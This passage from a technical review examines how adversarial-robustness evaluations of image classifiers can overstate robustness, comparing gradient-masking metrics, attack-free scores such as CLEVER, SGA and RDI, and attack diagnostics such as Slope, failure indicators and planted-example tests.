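Robustness information does better here, although Gomes ranked it last. The three models on which PGD is badly wrong have the lowest values of all 25, on both training and test images, and the undefended networks score higher. Gomes attributes the metric's poor results to its complete dependence on DeepFool, and adds that a robust network has a more distant boundary, which makes the comparison less fair. Another possible reason is that Gomes judged the metric by how well it predicts the failure of FGSM. It gives a high score to the network trained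 on FGSM examples at 16/255, which counts as an error under that criterion, but PGD works well on that network. DeepFool uses differences between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, so it may avoid the imbalance that Ma and colleagues describe. Three models are far too few to establish any of this, and nobody predicted the pattern, but it is worth testing on other defenses that defeat PGD.

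Earlier work also gives reason for caution about using masking metrics to estimate how much an evaluation overstates robustness. Ma and colleagues proposed the gradient imbalance ratio to measure the kind of masking they studied. They take the pixels where the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions and group them by which part is stronger. They then sum the gradient over each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. The ratio was high for both Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, but they state that it cannot predict how far an evaluation overestimates robustness. The ratio describes the gradient at a single point, and the imbalance can shrink during an attack.

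These metrics are perhaps easier to interpret when measured on a single network over time. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, tracked the average cosine between gradient signs at all pairs of PGD steps during adversarial training. In an unstable run, this average changed sharply within an epoch in which accuracy under PGD barely moved.

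### Using AutoAttack as the yardstick

Gomes's evidence that the metrics work depends on AutoAttack, the method they are supposed to replace. Gomes needed AutoAttack to find out which models masked their gradients. Without it, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation would have looked like two of the best defenses in the study, and their low cosines would have been evidence against the metric.

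This kind of argument can be sound. Doctors validate a cheap blood test against an expensive biopsy, and afterwards they can often skip the biopsy, provided that new patients resemble the ones in the trial. New defenses are less likely to resemble earlier ones, because researchers design them to behave differently. Six masked models, of which three come from single-step training and two from closely related methods with label smoothing, are a narrow basis for predicting how the next defense will score. The correlations also partly result from how the metrics are defined, since the FGSM-PGD cosine and the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD both compare the same two attacks.

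The precision of the numbers is less of a worry. The published attack accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests about 200 images per model. The SPSA figures for training images are all whole numbers, so that attack may have used only 100. With 200 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is too coarse to distinguish 67.5% from 67.0%, but the 28-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack on Feature Scatter is far larger than that error. Croce and Hein's 36.64% on the full test set also agrees well with Gomes's 39.0%. The metrics use a larger sample of 5,000 images per model.

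More seriously, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a fully differentiable image-processing stage in front of the classifier. Gradient attacks did surprisingly badly against them. Black-box attacks could still succeed against a single such network, so the evaluation also used ensembles that pick among several at random. On CIFAR-10, one ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy (±2.5 points) under AutoAttack, although such ensembles have almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

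A validation like Gomes's would count that ensemble as sound, so a metric that gave it a low score would appear to be wrong. Agreement with AutoAttack can therefore support the claim that a metric reproduces AutoAttack's results with less computation, but not the claim that it can replace an adaptive attack, because replacing one matters most for defenses on which AutoAttack fails. Testing the stronger claim would take defenses that withstood AutoAttack and later fell to an adaptive attack, with the metrics computed before anyone knew the outcome. Gomes compared the metrics with FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack, but not with any adaptive attack.

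## The case for ranking models without attacking them

A score that cannot replace a full attack may still help an evaluator decide which models to attack. A developer with hundreds of saved versions of a network, or a competition organizer with hundreds of entries, cannot attack them all thoroughly. Either could use an attack-free robustness score, which is meant to rank models by robustness without generating adversarial examples. Gomes's metrics instead measure how far a model's gradients are masked.

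Under this plan, giving a high score to a model with masked gradients does little harm, because the evaluator attacks the model next and, with a strong enough attack, finds the weakness. The error leads only to one unnecessary attack. A low score for a robust model is worse, because nobody attacks that model and the mistake stays hidden. The argument holds only if nobody treats the score itself as the result, but CLEVER, an early and well-known score, was intended to be used that way.

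### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER as a measure of robustness that would not depend on any attack. It estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, so that the prediction can switch to that class only if g falls to zero. If g never changes faster than L per unit of distance near the image x₀, no change smaller than

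g(x₀) / L

can close the gap. With a lead of 2 and L = 4, for example, the prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.5. L is the largest gradient norm of g in the neighborhood, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. CLEVER therefore takes the gradient at many random points around the image and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

With the true L, the ratio would be a guaranteed lower bound. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that gradient masking makes the estimated bound too large. Goodfellow's example puts a rounding step in front of an undefended network. The gradient is then zero at practically every sampled point, so the estimate of L is zero and the network looks extremely robust, although it is as fragile as before.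 CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also described a version with very steep, narrow ramps in place of the jumps. The theory covers that function, but random samples almost never land on a ramp. Saturated units inside an ordinary network can have the same effect by accident, because computers round very small gradients to zero, and the user would get a good score with no warning.

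In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the class scores before their conversion to probabilities, so an overconfident output doesn't make its gradients vanish. It also samples many points, so a small irregularity near the image should matter little. For steps without a derivative, they adopted Athalye and colleagues' backward pass differentiable approximation, which skips the step when computing the gradient. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and neither of the two steps they tried made the network look more robust. The average CLEVER score for the runner-up class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after they cut each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

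That addresses the rounding example, but Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows about such a step can remove it. The approximation requires the same knowledge, which an evaluator gets by studying the defense, just as they would to design an adaptive attack. Using the class scores prevents saturation only at the end of the network, but Goodfellow's saturated units could be anywhere inside it.

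In CLEVER's original evaluation, Weng and colleagues counted it as a success that networks with defensive distillation got better scores. This defense retrains a network on another network's output probabilities. In their reply, the researchers acknowledged that attackers can bypass it by working on the class scores. The better CLEVER scores may still have been correct, because a failed defense can move the boundary a little, but they would have given a false impression of how much protection the defense offered.

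### Structural Gradient Alignment

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), meant only to rank models correctly as a "first stage" before attacks or certification. The suggested users include outside auditors, developers choosing among saved versions of a model, and competition organizers who don't want to expose private test images. The paper states that SGA scores are not "substitutes for attack-based or certified evaluation".

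The method relies on a hypothesis about gradients. In a robust model, they tend to follow the outlines of things in the image, while in a fragile model they look more like scattered noise. To score a model on one image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Run the model, take its predicted class as the label, and compute one gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Keep only the sign of each gradient value, optionally setting small values to zero, and draw the result as a gray picture.
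3. Turn the image gray as well, and smooth both pictures in the same way, for instance by halving the resolution and restoring it.
4. Make an edge map of each picture. At every pixel, compare the neighbors on the left and right and those above and below, and mark the pixels where the brightness changes most, for instance the top 5%.
5. Measure how far the two edge maps overlap.

One of the overlap measures is the Dice coefficient. If A and B are the sets of marked pixels,

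Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If each map marks 2,500 pixels and they have 750 in common, the result is 1,500/5,000 = 0.3. Two unrelated maps that each cover 5% of the picture would score about 0.05. The evaluator can instead use SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, or average the two scores. The model's final score is its average over a few images, ten in the main experiments. The images don't need labels and don't have to be related to the model's task, so Wang and colleagues used photographs of faces and places.

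#### How well the ranking agrees with PGD

Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 models in four pools. Two pools contain ImageNet classifiers, one for attacks limited by overall (ℓ2) distance and one for attacks limited by the largest pixel change (ℓ∞). The third contains vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to text, and the fourth contains larger models that answer questions about images. Each pool's reference ranking comes from 50-step PGD.

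The measure of success is pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that SGA and PGD put in the same order. A random ranking would score 50% on average and a fully reversed one 0%, so SGA's average of 83.72% is about two thirds of the way from chance to a perfect match. With few models, a high score can also come from luck. Five models form ten pairs, and a random ranking puts at least seven of them in the same order as PGD about one time in four.

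The table gives pairwise agreement in percent, averaged over the face and place photographs.

| Pool | Models | SGA | SGA, settings chosen with the answer known | SGA, scrambled gradients | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, ℓ2 | 13 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| Classifiers, ℓ∞ | 14 | 87.0 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| Vision-language models | 7 | 78.5 | 95.6 | 47.5 | 73.3 |
| Question-answering models | 5 | 73.1 | 99.5 | 43.7 | 43.0 |
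| Average of the four pools | | 83.7 | 97.8 | 62.1 | 71.7 |

SGA beats CLEVER in every pool and needs only one gradient per image. But the highest figure comes from an easy pool. Twelve of its 13 models come from adversarially training three networks with four different budgets each, and the last is undefended. The models' accuracy under PGD ranges from 75% to zero and follows the training budget exactly, so any score that rises with the strength of adversarial training should do well. The average over the other three pools is 79.5%.

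The results depend heavily on the settings, and the choices in the five steps combine into 4,608 configurations. To get 83.72%, Wang and colleagues chose the configuration that spread the models' scores most widely, which requires no knowledge of their robustness. They reached 97.82% by choosing the configuration that best matched the PGD order, so this figure is an upper bound that no evaluator could reach in practice. It means little for the smallest pool, because five models can be ordered in only 120 ways and 4,608 unrelated rankings would include about 38 perfect ones. Luck cannot explain the 96.3% for 14 models, so SGA probably contains more information than the usable versions extract. Extracting it seems hard, however. Even when Wang and colleagues chose the configuration from the known order of every model in the pool except one, average agreement rose only to 85.36%.

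They also tested whether the score works because the gradient overlaps with the image. They moved the gradient's pixels to random places so that its edges could no longer line up with the image's. Agreement fell to about chance in the two language-related pools, which supports the hypothesis. But it stayed at 78% to 79% for the classifiers, which means much of SGA's success there has another source. Some configurations discard gradient values below a fixed size, and this may contribute by letting the gradient's overall size affect the score.

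#### Vision transformers

SGA is weaker on vision transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Their gradients tend to break up along the patches, which disturbs the edge map. When Wang and colleagues ranked each architecture separately, SGA ordered three convolutional ConvNeXt classifiers correctly every time. It ordered the only pair of standard vision transformers among the ℓ∞ classifiers correctly in 78% of trials with faces and 80% with places. For three models of another transformer type, XCiT, agreement was 87% with faces and 94% with places. Three Swin transformers, which relate patches mainly within local windows, caused no difficulty. All of these figures come from configurations chosen when the correct order was already known, so an evaluator without that knowledge should expect worse. The comparison is also rough because each group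 contains so few models.

Screening with SGA can exclude a model that PGD ranks highly. PGD ranked the vision-language model ViT-L-14_TeCoA4 first of seven, but SGA usually ranked it fifth, so an evaluator who used SGA to choose four models for full attacks would usually have skipped it. If PGD had also ranked it fifth, agreement on the face photographs would have risen from 80.1% to 97.0%, so this model accounts for most of the disagreement in its pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks and SGA may capture different properties. PGD may also have overestimated the model's robustness, but their AutoAttack results can't settle this because they cover only the 14 ℓ∞ classifiers.

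#### No known masked defense among the models

Of the 38 models, 35 are adversarially trained or contain an adversarially trained image encoder. The other three have no defense: a standard ResNet-50, the original CLIP model and a question-answering model that uses CLIP's image encoder. Two of the adversarially trained classifiers also have a step, added after training, that suppresses small variations in their internal features. This step could affect gradients, but both classifiers rank at the top of their pool under PGD and AutoAttack.

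The attack results also suggest that masking had little effect on the ranking of the ℓ∞ classifiers, since PGD and AutoAttack order 88 of their 91 pairs the same way. Gomes's test results in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* show that the two rankings can differ much more when masked defenses are included. Among the 11 published defenses in that study, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation took the top two places under PGD but fell below eight of the others under AutoAttack. These two defenses alone account for 16 reversals among the 55 pairs.

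The 83.72% therefore shows that SGA can roughly order models that PGD already orders reasonably well, but it gives little evidence about whether SGA can detect masking. The three pairs on which PGD and AutoAttack disagree provide only weak evidence. With the configuration chosen without any robustness data, SGA agreed with AutoAttack on these pairs in 99% of comparisons using faces and 71% using places. With the configuration tuned to PGD, it agreed with PGD in 85% and 91%, respectively. Adding several defenses like Feature Scatter to a pool would be a better test, because it would show whether SGA ranks them as PGD does or as AutoAttack does.

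This gap in the evidence weakens the case for screening only a little, because a masked model with a high score would still go through a full attack. It matters more for an outside auditor who has no suitable test images and may be unable to run that attack.

### RDI and Auto-ART's screening gate

The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) uses no gradients at all. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, borrowed the idea from cluster analysis, where good clusters are compact and far apart. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary test images and records a feature vector for each, taken near the end of the network. The images are then grouped by predicted class, and each group has a center, the average of its vectors. IntraD is the average distance from the images to the center of their own group. InterD is the average distance from the group centers to the center of all the groups. The score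 is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1. If InterD is 10 and IntraD is 4, RDI is 0.6. If the groups spread out until IntraD is 8, RDI falls to 0.2. Song and colleagues reason that compact, well-separated groups leave the typical image far from a decision boundary, so an attacker has to change the image more.

The RDI experiments covered six convolutional architectures on five image datasets, a vision transformer on one of those datasets, and speech recognizers, including transformers. Within each dataset, models with higher RDI also had higher average accuracy under four attacks. Computing RDI took about a thirtieth of the time that PGD took. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AlexNet had an RDI of 0.59 and an average accuracy under attack of 22%, while ResNet-50 had 0.66 and 27%. Adversarial training raised RDI for almost every model.

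The attacks in this comparison were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD was allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the limit. Song and colleagues also averaged the results of the four attacks, so a weak attack could raise a model's score, which cannot happen in AutoAttack. Their main ranking apparently covers models without a defense. In Gomes's tests, PGD reduced such models to zero accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would leave no differences in robustness to rank. The result for adversarial training is more persuasive because it compares models that do differ in robustness.

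A defense cannot raise its RDI merely by making gradients useless. A rounding step that makes CLEVER overestimate robustness would hardly change the features of ordinary images, so RDI would stay about the same and would not reveal the gradient masking. RDI also doesn't measure how far a small change to an image moves its features. Two networks could produce identical features for every test image, and so have identical RDI, even if only one resists small changes. Song and colleagues tested no defense known to mask its gradients and did not compare RDI with AutoAttack.

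Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, combines a modified version of RDI with a masking check in a screening gate that runs before any attack. The gate may be useful for finding weak models, but Talluri's results give no good reason to believe that it detects masked ones. Talluri calls the masking check FOSC, the name of an existing measure from optimization, but defines it as the average norm of the loss gradient, which Gomes tested but did not recommend. The gate flags a model if this average exceeds 0.1. Among ten CIFAR-10 models, it flagged Sehwag2021 and Wong2020Fast, the two least robust, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gomes had found no sign of masking in Wong2020Fast. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, its accuracy declined gradually from 55.0% under FGSM to 49.5% under PGD and 42.5% under AutoAttack, and its FGSM-PGD cosine of 0.69 was typical of the sound defenses.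 Talluri also reports that the gate detected 11 of 12 "known-masking configurations", but never lists them, and chose the 0.1 threshold to reach that rate on the same 12.

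## The case for using diagnostics to repair attacks

When PGD fails on 60 of 100 images, an evaluator needs to know whether the attack itself went wrong. An attack diagnostic checks for this. If it finds a fault, the evaluator repairs the attack and runs it again, so the published figure still comes from an attack. This plan depends less on a low-compute measurement than Gomes's does. A false alarm creates some extra work, and a missed fault leaves the evaluator no worse off than without the diagnostic, as long as they don't treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the model is robust.

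### Slope

In 2021, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, proposed a diagnostic that needs only one step of the attack. It compares the rise in loss that the gradient predicts with the rise that the step achieves. If g is the gradient and every pixel moves by η in the direction of its sign, the predicted rise is η times the sum of the absolute gradient values, written η‖g‖₁. The metric is

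S = η‖g‖₁ / (L(x + η · sign(g)) − L(x))

A value near 1 means the prediction was accurate. A value of zero or less means the gradient has vanished or the step lowered the loss. In either case, the evaluator should debug the attack.

Pintor and colleagues tried Slope on four networks. In their examples, the k-winners-take-all network scored −0.002, which means the loss fell 500 times as much as the gradient had predicted it would rise. That is plausible for a network whose output changes in jumps. A defensively distilled network scored 0.000 with the cross-entropy loss and 1.003 with a loss computed from the raw class scores. An adversarially trained network scored 1.188 and an undefended one 0.260. Unlike Gomes's cosine, Slope therefore did not flag the undefended network.

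Pintor and colleagues describe any S of 1 or more as ideal, but S exceeds 1 when the gradient overstates the gain from a step. On the curve −1 + 6δ − 6δ², the gradient predicts that a step of 0.9 will raise the loss by 5.4, but the loss rises by only 0.54, so S is 10. As the real gain shrinks toward zero, S grows without limit, and once the loss falls, S becomes a large negative number. Small steps make this less likely, and Pintor and colleagues used steps that moved pixels by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, an attack can also fail after its first step, and Slope does not cover such failures.

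### Six indicators for the whole attack

Much the same group then examined complete attack runs in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021). They divided gradient attacks into steps: choosing a starting point, replacing any part of the model that has no usable derivative, following the gradient, staying within the budget and returning a result. They listed six ways an attack can fail and gave each one an indicator and a fix. The evaluator computes the indicators separately for each image.

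| Indicator | Condition for an alarm | Failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | Part of the model has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable | Backward pass differentiable approximation |
| I2, unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Randomness or a jagged loss surface makes the gradient uninformative | Average the loss over many random variations |
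| I3, silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that is not one | The code returns the last point | Return the best point |
| I4, incomplete optimization | The last 10 iterations brought 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | The attack took too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Run more iterations or enlarge the step |
| I5, transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defense | Use a loss and a stand-in that include the whole defense |
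| I6, unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | The search is stuck in a flat region or poor local optimum | Change the loss |

For I2, the evaluator takes 100 random points very close to the image and averages the relative change in the loss, with a cap of 100%. The average was 41% for k-winners-take-all, 100% for a defense that randomly transforms its input, and about 3% or less for the other seven models. Pintor and colleagues chose the 10% threshold after seeing these figures, but any value from 10% to 30% would have separated the two groups. This wide gap makes their choice less worrying than Talluri's threshold. Pintor and colleagues also kept the thresholds low because they considered it worse to miss a flawed evaluation than to question a sound one.

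Defensive distillation produces a loss surface so flat that small changes to the input do not affect the loss. Its average I2 is therefore zero, which makes it look perfectly stable, but I1 detects the problem because the gradient is zero. Using separate indicators for jagged and flat surfaces avoids the ambiguity of Gomes's gradient norm.

I4 uses the best loss the attack has found so far. Suppose this climbs from 0 to 5 over 50 iterations, including a rise from 4.8 to 5 in the last ten. Those ten iterations account for 0.2/5 = 4% of the gain, so the attack had not finished. If an attack runs for only ten iterations, they account for the entire gain, and I4 flags the attack whenever the loss has improved at all. This is reasonable, because ten iterations are too few to show that the loss has leveled off.

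I3 detects an ordinary programming mistake. PGD can enter an adversarial region and then leave it, so code that returns only the last point may discard a successful adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, I3 flagged 23 of 100 images. Returning the best point would presumably have lowered that evaluation's robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% with no other change. Relatedly, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which distorts the result if someone then tests its output on a different model.

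Pintor and colleagues apply the indicators in a fixed order:

1. Before the attack, compute I1 and I2 on ten random images. One alarm is enough to apply the corresponding fix.
2. Run the attack on all the images.
3. Check I3, I4 and I5, apply the fixes they call for, and repeat the attack on the affected images.
4. If these indicators raise no alarm but the attack still fails, compute I6 on ten images, and change the loss if necessary.

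The order matters because some indicators mean little until the evaluator has fixed earlier problems. For example, the loss on a jagged surface can stop improving because the gradient is useless, so Pintor and colleagues did not trust I4 where I2 was triggered.

### The defenses they re-evaluated

In the main experiment, the researchers reproduced the original attack on each of seven published defenses, used the indicators to repair it, and compared the result with two versions of APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 100 test images per model. The last column lists the alarms that the original attack triggered.

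| Defense | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | I1, I6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | I2, I3, I4, I6 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | I2, I3, I4 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | I4, I6 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | I5 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | I4, I5, I6 |
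| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | I4, I6 |

As controls, they also ran PGD on an undefended network, where robust accuracy was 0%, and an adversarially trained one, where it was 48%. No indicator triggered in either case.

Attacks that use the cross-entropy loss have almost no effect on defensive distillation, as with the overconfident network by Atzmon and colleagues. Computing the loss from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities repaired the attack and lowered robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

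To repair the attack on k-winners-take-all, the researchers averaged the loss over 2,000 random variations of the input, returned the best point instead of the last one, and ran more iterations. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. With 100 images, the 9% has a standard error of about three points, which is small next to the drop. I4 still flagged 6% of the images and I6 flagged two of the ten it checked, so the researchers concluded that the attack could be improved further, which they could not have told from the 9% alone.

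The JPEG compression defense was combined with an output layer that makes gradients misleading. Attacking it directly triggered indicator I1, because compression has no usable derivative. The original evaluation had therefore attacked the network without compression and tested the resulting images on the defended network. Indicator I5 flagged 78% of the images because they fooled the undefended network but not the defended one. The repaired attack approximated the derivatives of the compression and the misleading layer, and it searched for confident misclassifications instead of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Robust accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

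The detector by Yu and colleagues measures how much the network's decision changes around an input and rejects suspicious cases. They tested it with a version of PGD that multiplied the raw gradient by the step size instead of using only the gradient's sign. The gradients were so small that the attack barely changed the images. The diagnostic I4 flagged 74% of the images, and I6 flagged eight of ten. Switching to standard PGD steps and doubling the iterations reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

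These repairs are less impressive than the drops make them look, because six of the seven defenses were already known to be flawed. The researchers had chosen them for that reason and largely used fixes from earlier adaptive attacks. Nobody had previously shown a problem with the evaluation of the seventh, Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs. Several of the same researchers had invented that defense.

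The comparison with AutoAttack is also incomplete because it included only the two versions of APGD and left out FAB and Square Attack. The full ensemble's robust accuracy can be no higher than the lower of the two APGD results, which is already 3% or less for four of the seven defenses. The repaired attack was much stronger only on k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack might have closed part of the gap, since it was the best component in Croce and Hein's tests of that defense. Still, the results show that APGD can fail badly and that the indicators often identify its failed runs. On Deep Neural Rejection, for instance, the class scores were so similar that the denominator of the DLR loss was nearly zero, and indicator I6 flagged the failure.

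A program can apply some of the fixes, such as keeping the best point or adding iterations, but Pintor and colleagues say that the fixes for I5 and I6 are hard to automate. An alarm from I5 shows that the attack doesn't account for something in the defense, and someone has to work out what it is and write a loss that includes it. Other researchers have tried searching automatically over attack settings and losses, which takes much more computation.

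### Missed faults and false alarms

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of their indicators is triggered. They compare the indicators to software tests, which catch known kinds of errors but can't prove that a program has none.

Indicators of Attack Failure did not test Feature Scatter, but this defense shows how easily the indicators could miss a fault. In Gomes's experiment, PGD with an unlimited budget failed against it on only 0.5% of the training images. At that rate, checking I6 on ten images would miss the failure about 95% of the time. A larger sample would help, but I6 would still need to catch a rare event to expose a large overestimate of robustness.

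Even when an attack works properly, its loss curves and gradients reveal little about how robust the model is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 images per network. Two networks adversarially trained with different budgets differed substantially in robust accuracy, but they had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated them more clearly, but that measures the attack's success rather than the shape of the loss surface.

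*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the indicators more suitably, to check its own PGD attacks. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data are more robust, possibly because PGD had failed unnoticed on the larger networks. The team found none of the known failures in its PGD runs and concluded that larger networks were more robust. The team, which included several of the indicators' inventors, still ran AutoAttack as a second check.

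Diagnostics can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more published models, five of them from RobustBench, and I6 flagged all six. They called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for the five RobustBench models, on which the unlimited attack failed for two to five of ten images. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed no result below AutoAttack's for the models by Carmon, Sehwag, Wu and Ding and their colleagues. For those by Rebuffi and colleagues, the best known results were at most 0.06 points lower.

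An attack with an unlimited budget may get stuck in flat regions far from the image, which an attack with a normal budget would never reach. In Gomes's tests, PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image against all nine published defenses judged sound, so the alarms may also depend on how APGD behaves with an unlimited budget.

The alarm is more convincing for the sixth model, which comes from Stutz and colleagues. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and robust accuracy was still 90% under both versions of APGD. At the same budget, the best-known figure for the top model on RobustBench is 73.71%.

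### The RobustBench flag

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient attacks achieved. This automatically checks for one of the usual signs of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats attacks with full access to the model. The check adds no extra computation for anyone running the full ensemble, but they still have to run it.

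The k-winners-take-all defense prompted this flag because Square Attack did much better against it than the gradient attacks. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, while AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. The flag had correctly indicated an overestimate, and simply adding restarts corrected most of it.

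Its weakness is that it relies on Square Attack, which the randomized ensembles in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* easily defeat. It does not flag a defense that defeats both Square Attack and the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues similarly object that black-box attacks need even more computation than gradient attacks to find adversarial examples.

RobustBench avoids some of these cases by restricting which models it admits. It excludes models that generally have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimization loop to make each prediction. AutoAttack can warn users when a model breaks one of these rules. The restrictions make the ranking more reliable, but they exclude many of the unusual defenses for which evaluators most need a diagnostic.

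In the current ranking, RobustBench's flag for potentially unreliable AutoAttack results identifies one overestimate of robustness but misses at least two others. It flags a defense called Stable Neural ODE, for which AutoAttack measured 71.28% robust accuracy. Adding adversarial examples made on the defense's underlying network lowers the figure to 64.20%. The flag misses two models with MeanSparse, a step that researchers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. APGD with an approximate derivative for that step lowered their robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%. I1 would probably have missed these overestimates too, since it requires the whole gradient to vanish. About a third of the 99 entries have no result for the flag.

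### Planting adversarial examples

Slope, the six indicators and the RobustBench flag all check for symptoms that researchers associate with failed attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't depend on knowing the symptoms. The test modifies the defense so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the original attack. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure on the real defense is little evidence that the defense is robust.

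The test keeps every layer of the network except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Around one image, the evaluator picks many random points well inside the budget and at least one at its edge (999 and one, respectively, in most of the experiments). The evaluator computes the network's features for these points and the original image, then trains a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, the edge points are adversarial examples by construction. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the image.

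The original attack then starts from the image and looks for any point within the budget that the new classifier puts in the second class. Zimmermann and colleagues require it to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random points as the attack uses queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

The test's difficulty depends on how closely the new decision boundary surrounds the planted point. Against a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, the original PGD attack, automatic PGD and FAB left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, the test scores of the two PGD attacks fell, but FAB still succeeded every time. Even a good attack can fail if the test is too hard, so the procedure starts with the hardest version and makes it easier until the attack nearly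 always succeeds. A weak attack can pass if the test becomes easy enough, so the comparison with random guessing is essential.

When a defense also has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the evaluator plants an example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects, and a sound attack should pass both tests.

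#### Results on thirteen evaluations

They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, some of which are also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand. Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed the test. Two of those eleven defenses had not been broken before, which makes them the most valuable evidence for the test.

The original attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored only 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the evaluation code let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. They froze these averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy dropped from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

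Yang and colleagues had reported 99% robust accuracy for a detector defense. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one because it targeted only the classifier, not the detector. A new attack that targeted both scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%. In both cases, the test gave reason to doubt a defense that nobody had yet broken, and a better attack then confirmed the doubt. Gomes's study contains no comparable prediction.

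The test missed two flawed evaluations. In the one by Sen and colleagues, the attack was designed to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its prediction. The test can't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly, so the predicted and correct classes are always the same.

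The other defense the test missed was Feature Scatter. Random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. They suggest that many more inner points might help. The test may also have missed Feature Scatter because the new last layer removes the imbalance that Ma and colleagues blamed for PGD's poor results. In a linear classifier with two classes, lowering one score and raising the other are essentially the same task. But this can't fully explain the miss, because the original evaluation of Adversarial Interpolation failed the test even though that defense has the same imbalance. Feature Scatter did score low on Gomes's cosine, so a masking metric can sometimes give grounds for suspicion when this test does not.

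An attack can also be useful even if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses still scored below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues took the low score on the defense by Shan and colleagues as a hint that a stronger attack was possible. The adversarial examples an attack finds are valid whatever its score, but a failing score is a reason to distrust the remaining robust accuracy.

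#### Why a known answer avoids circularity

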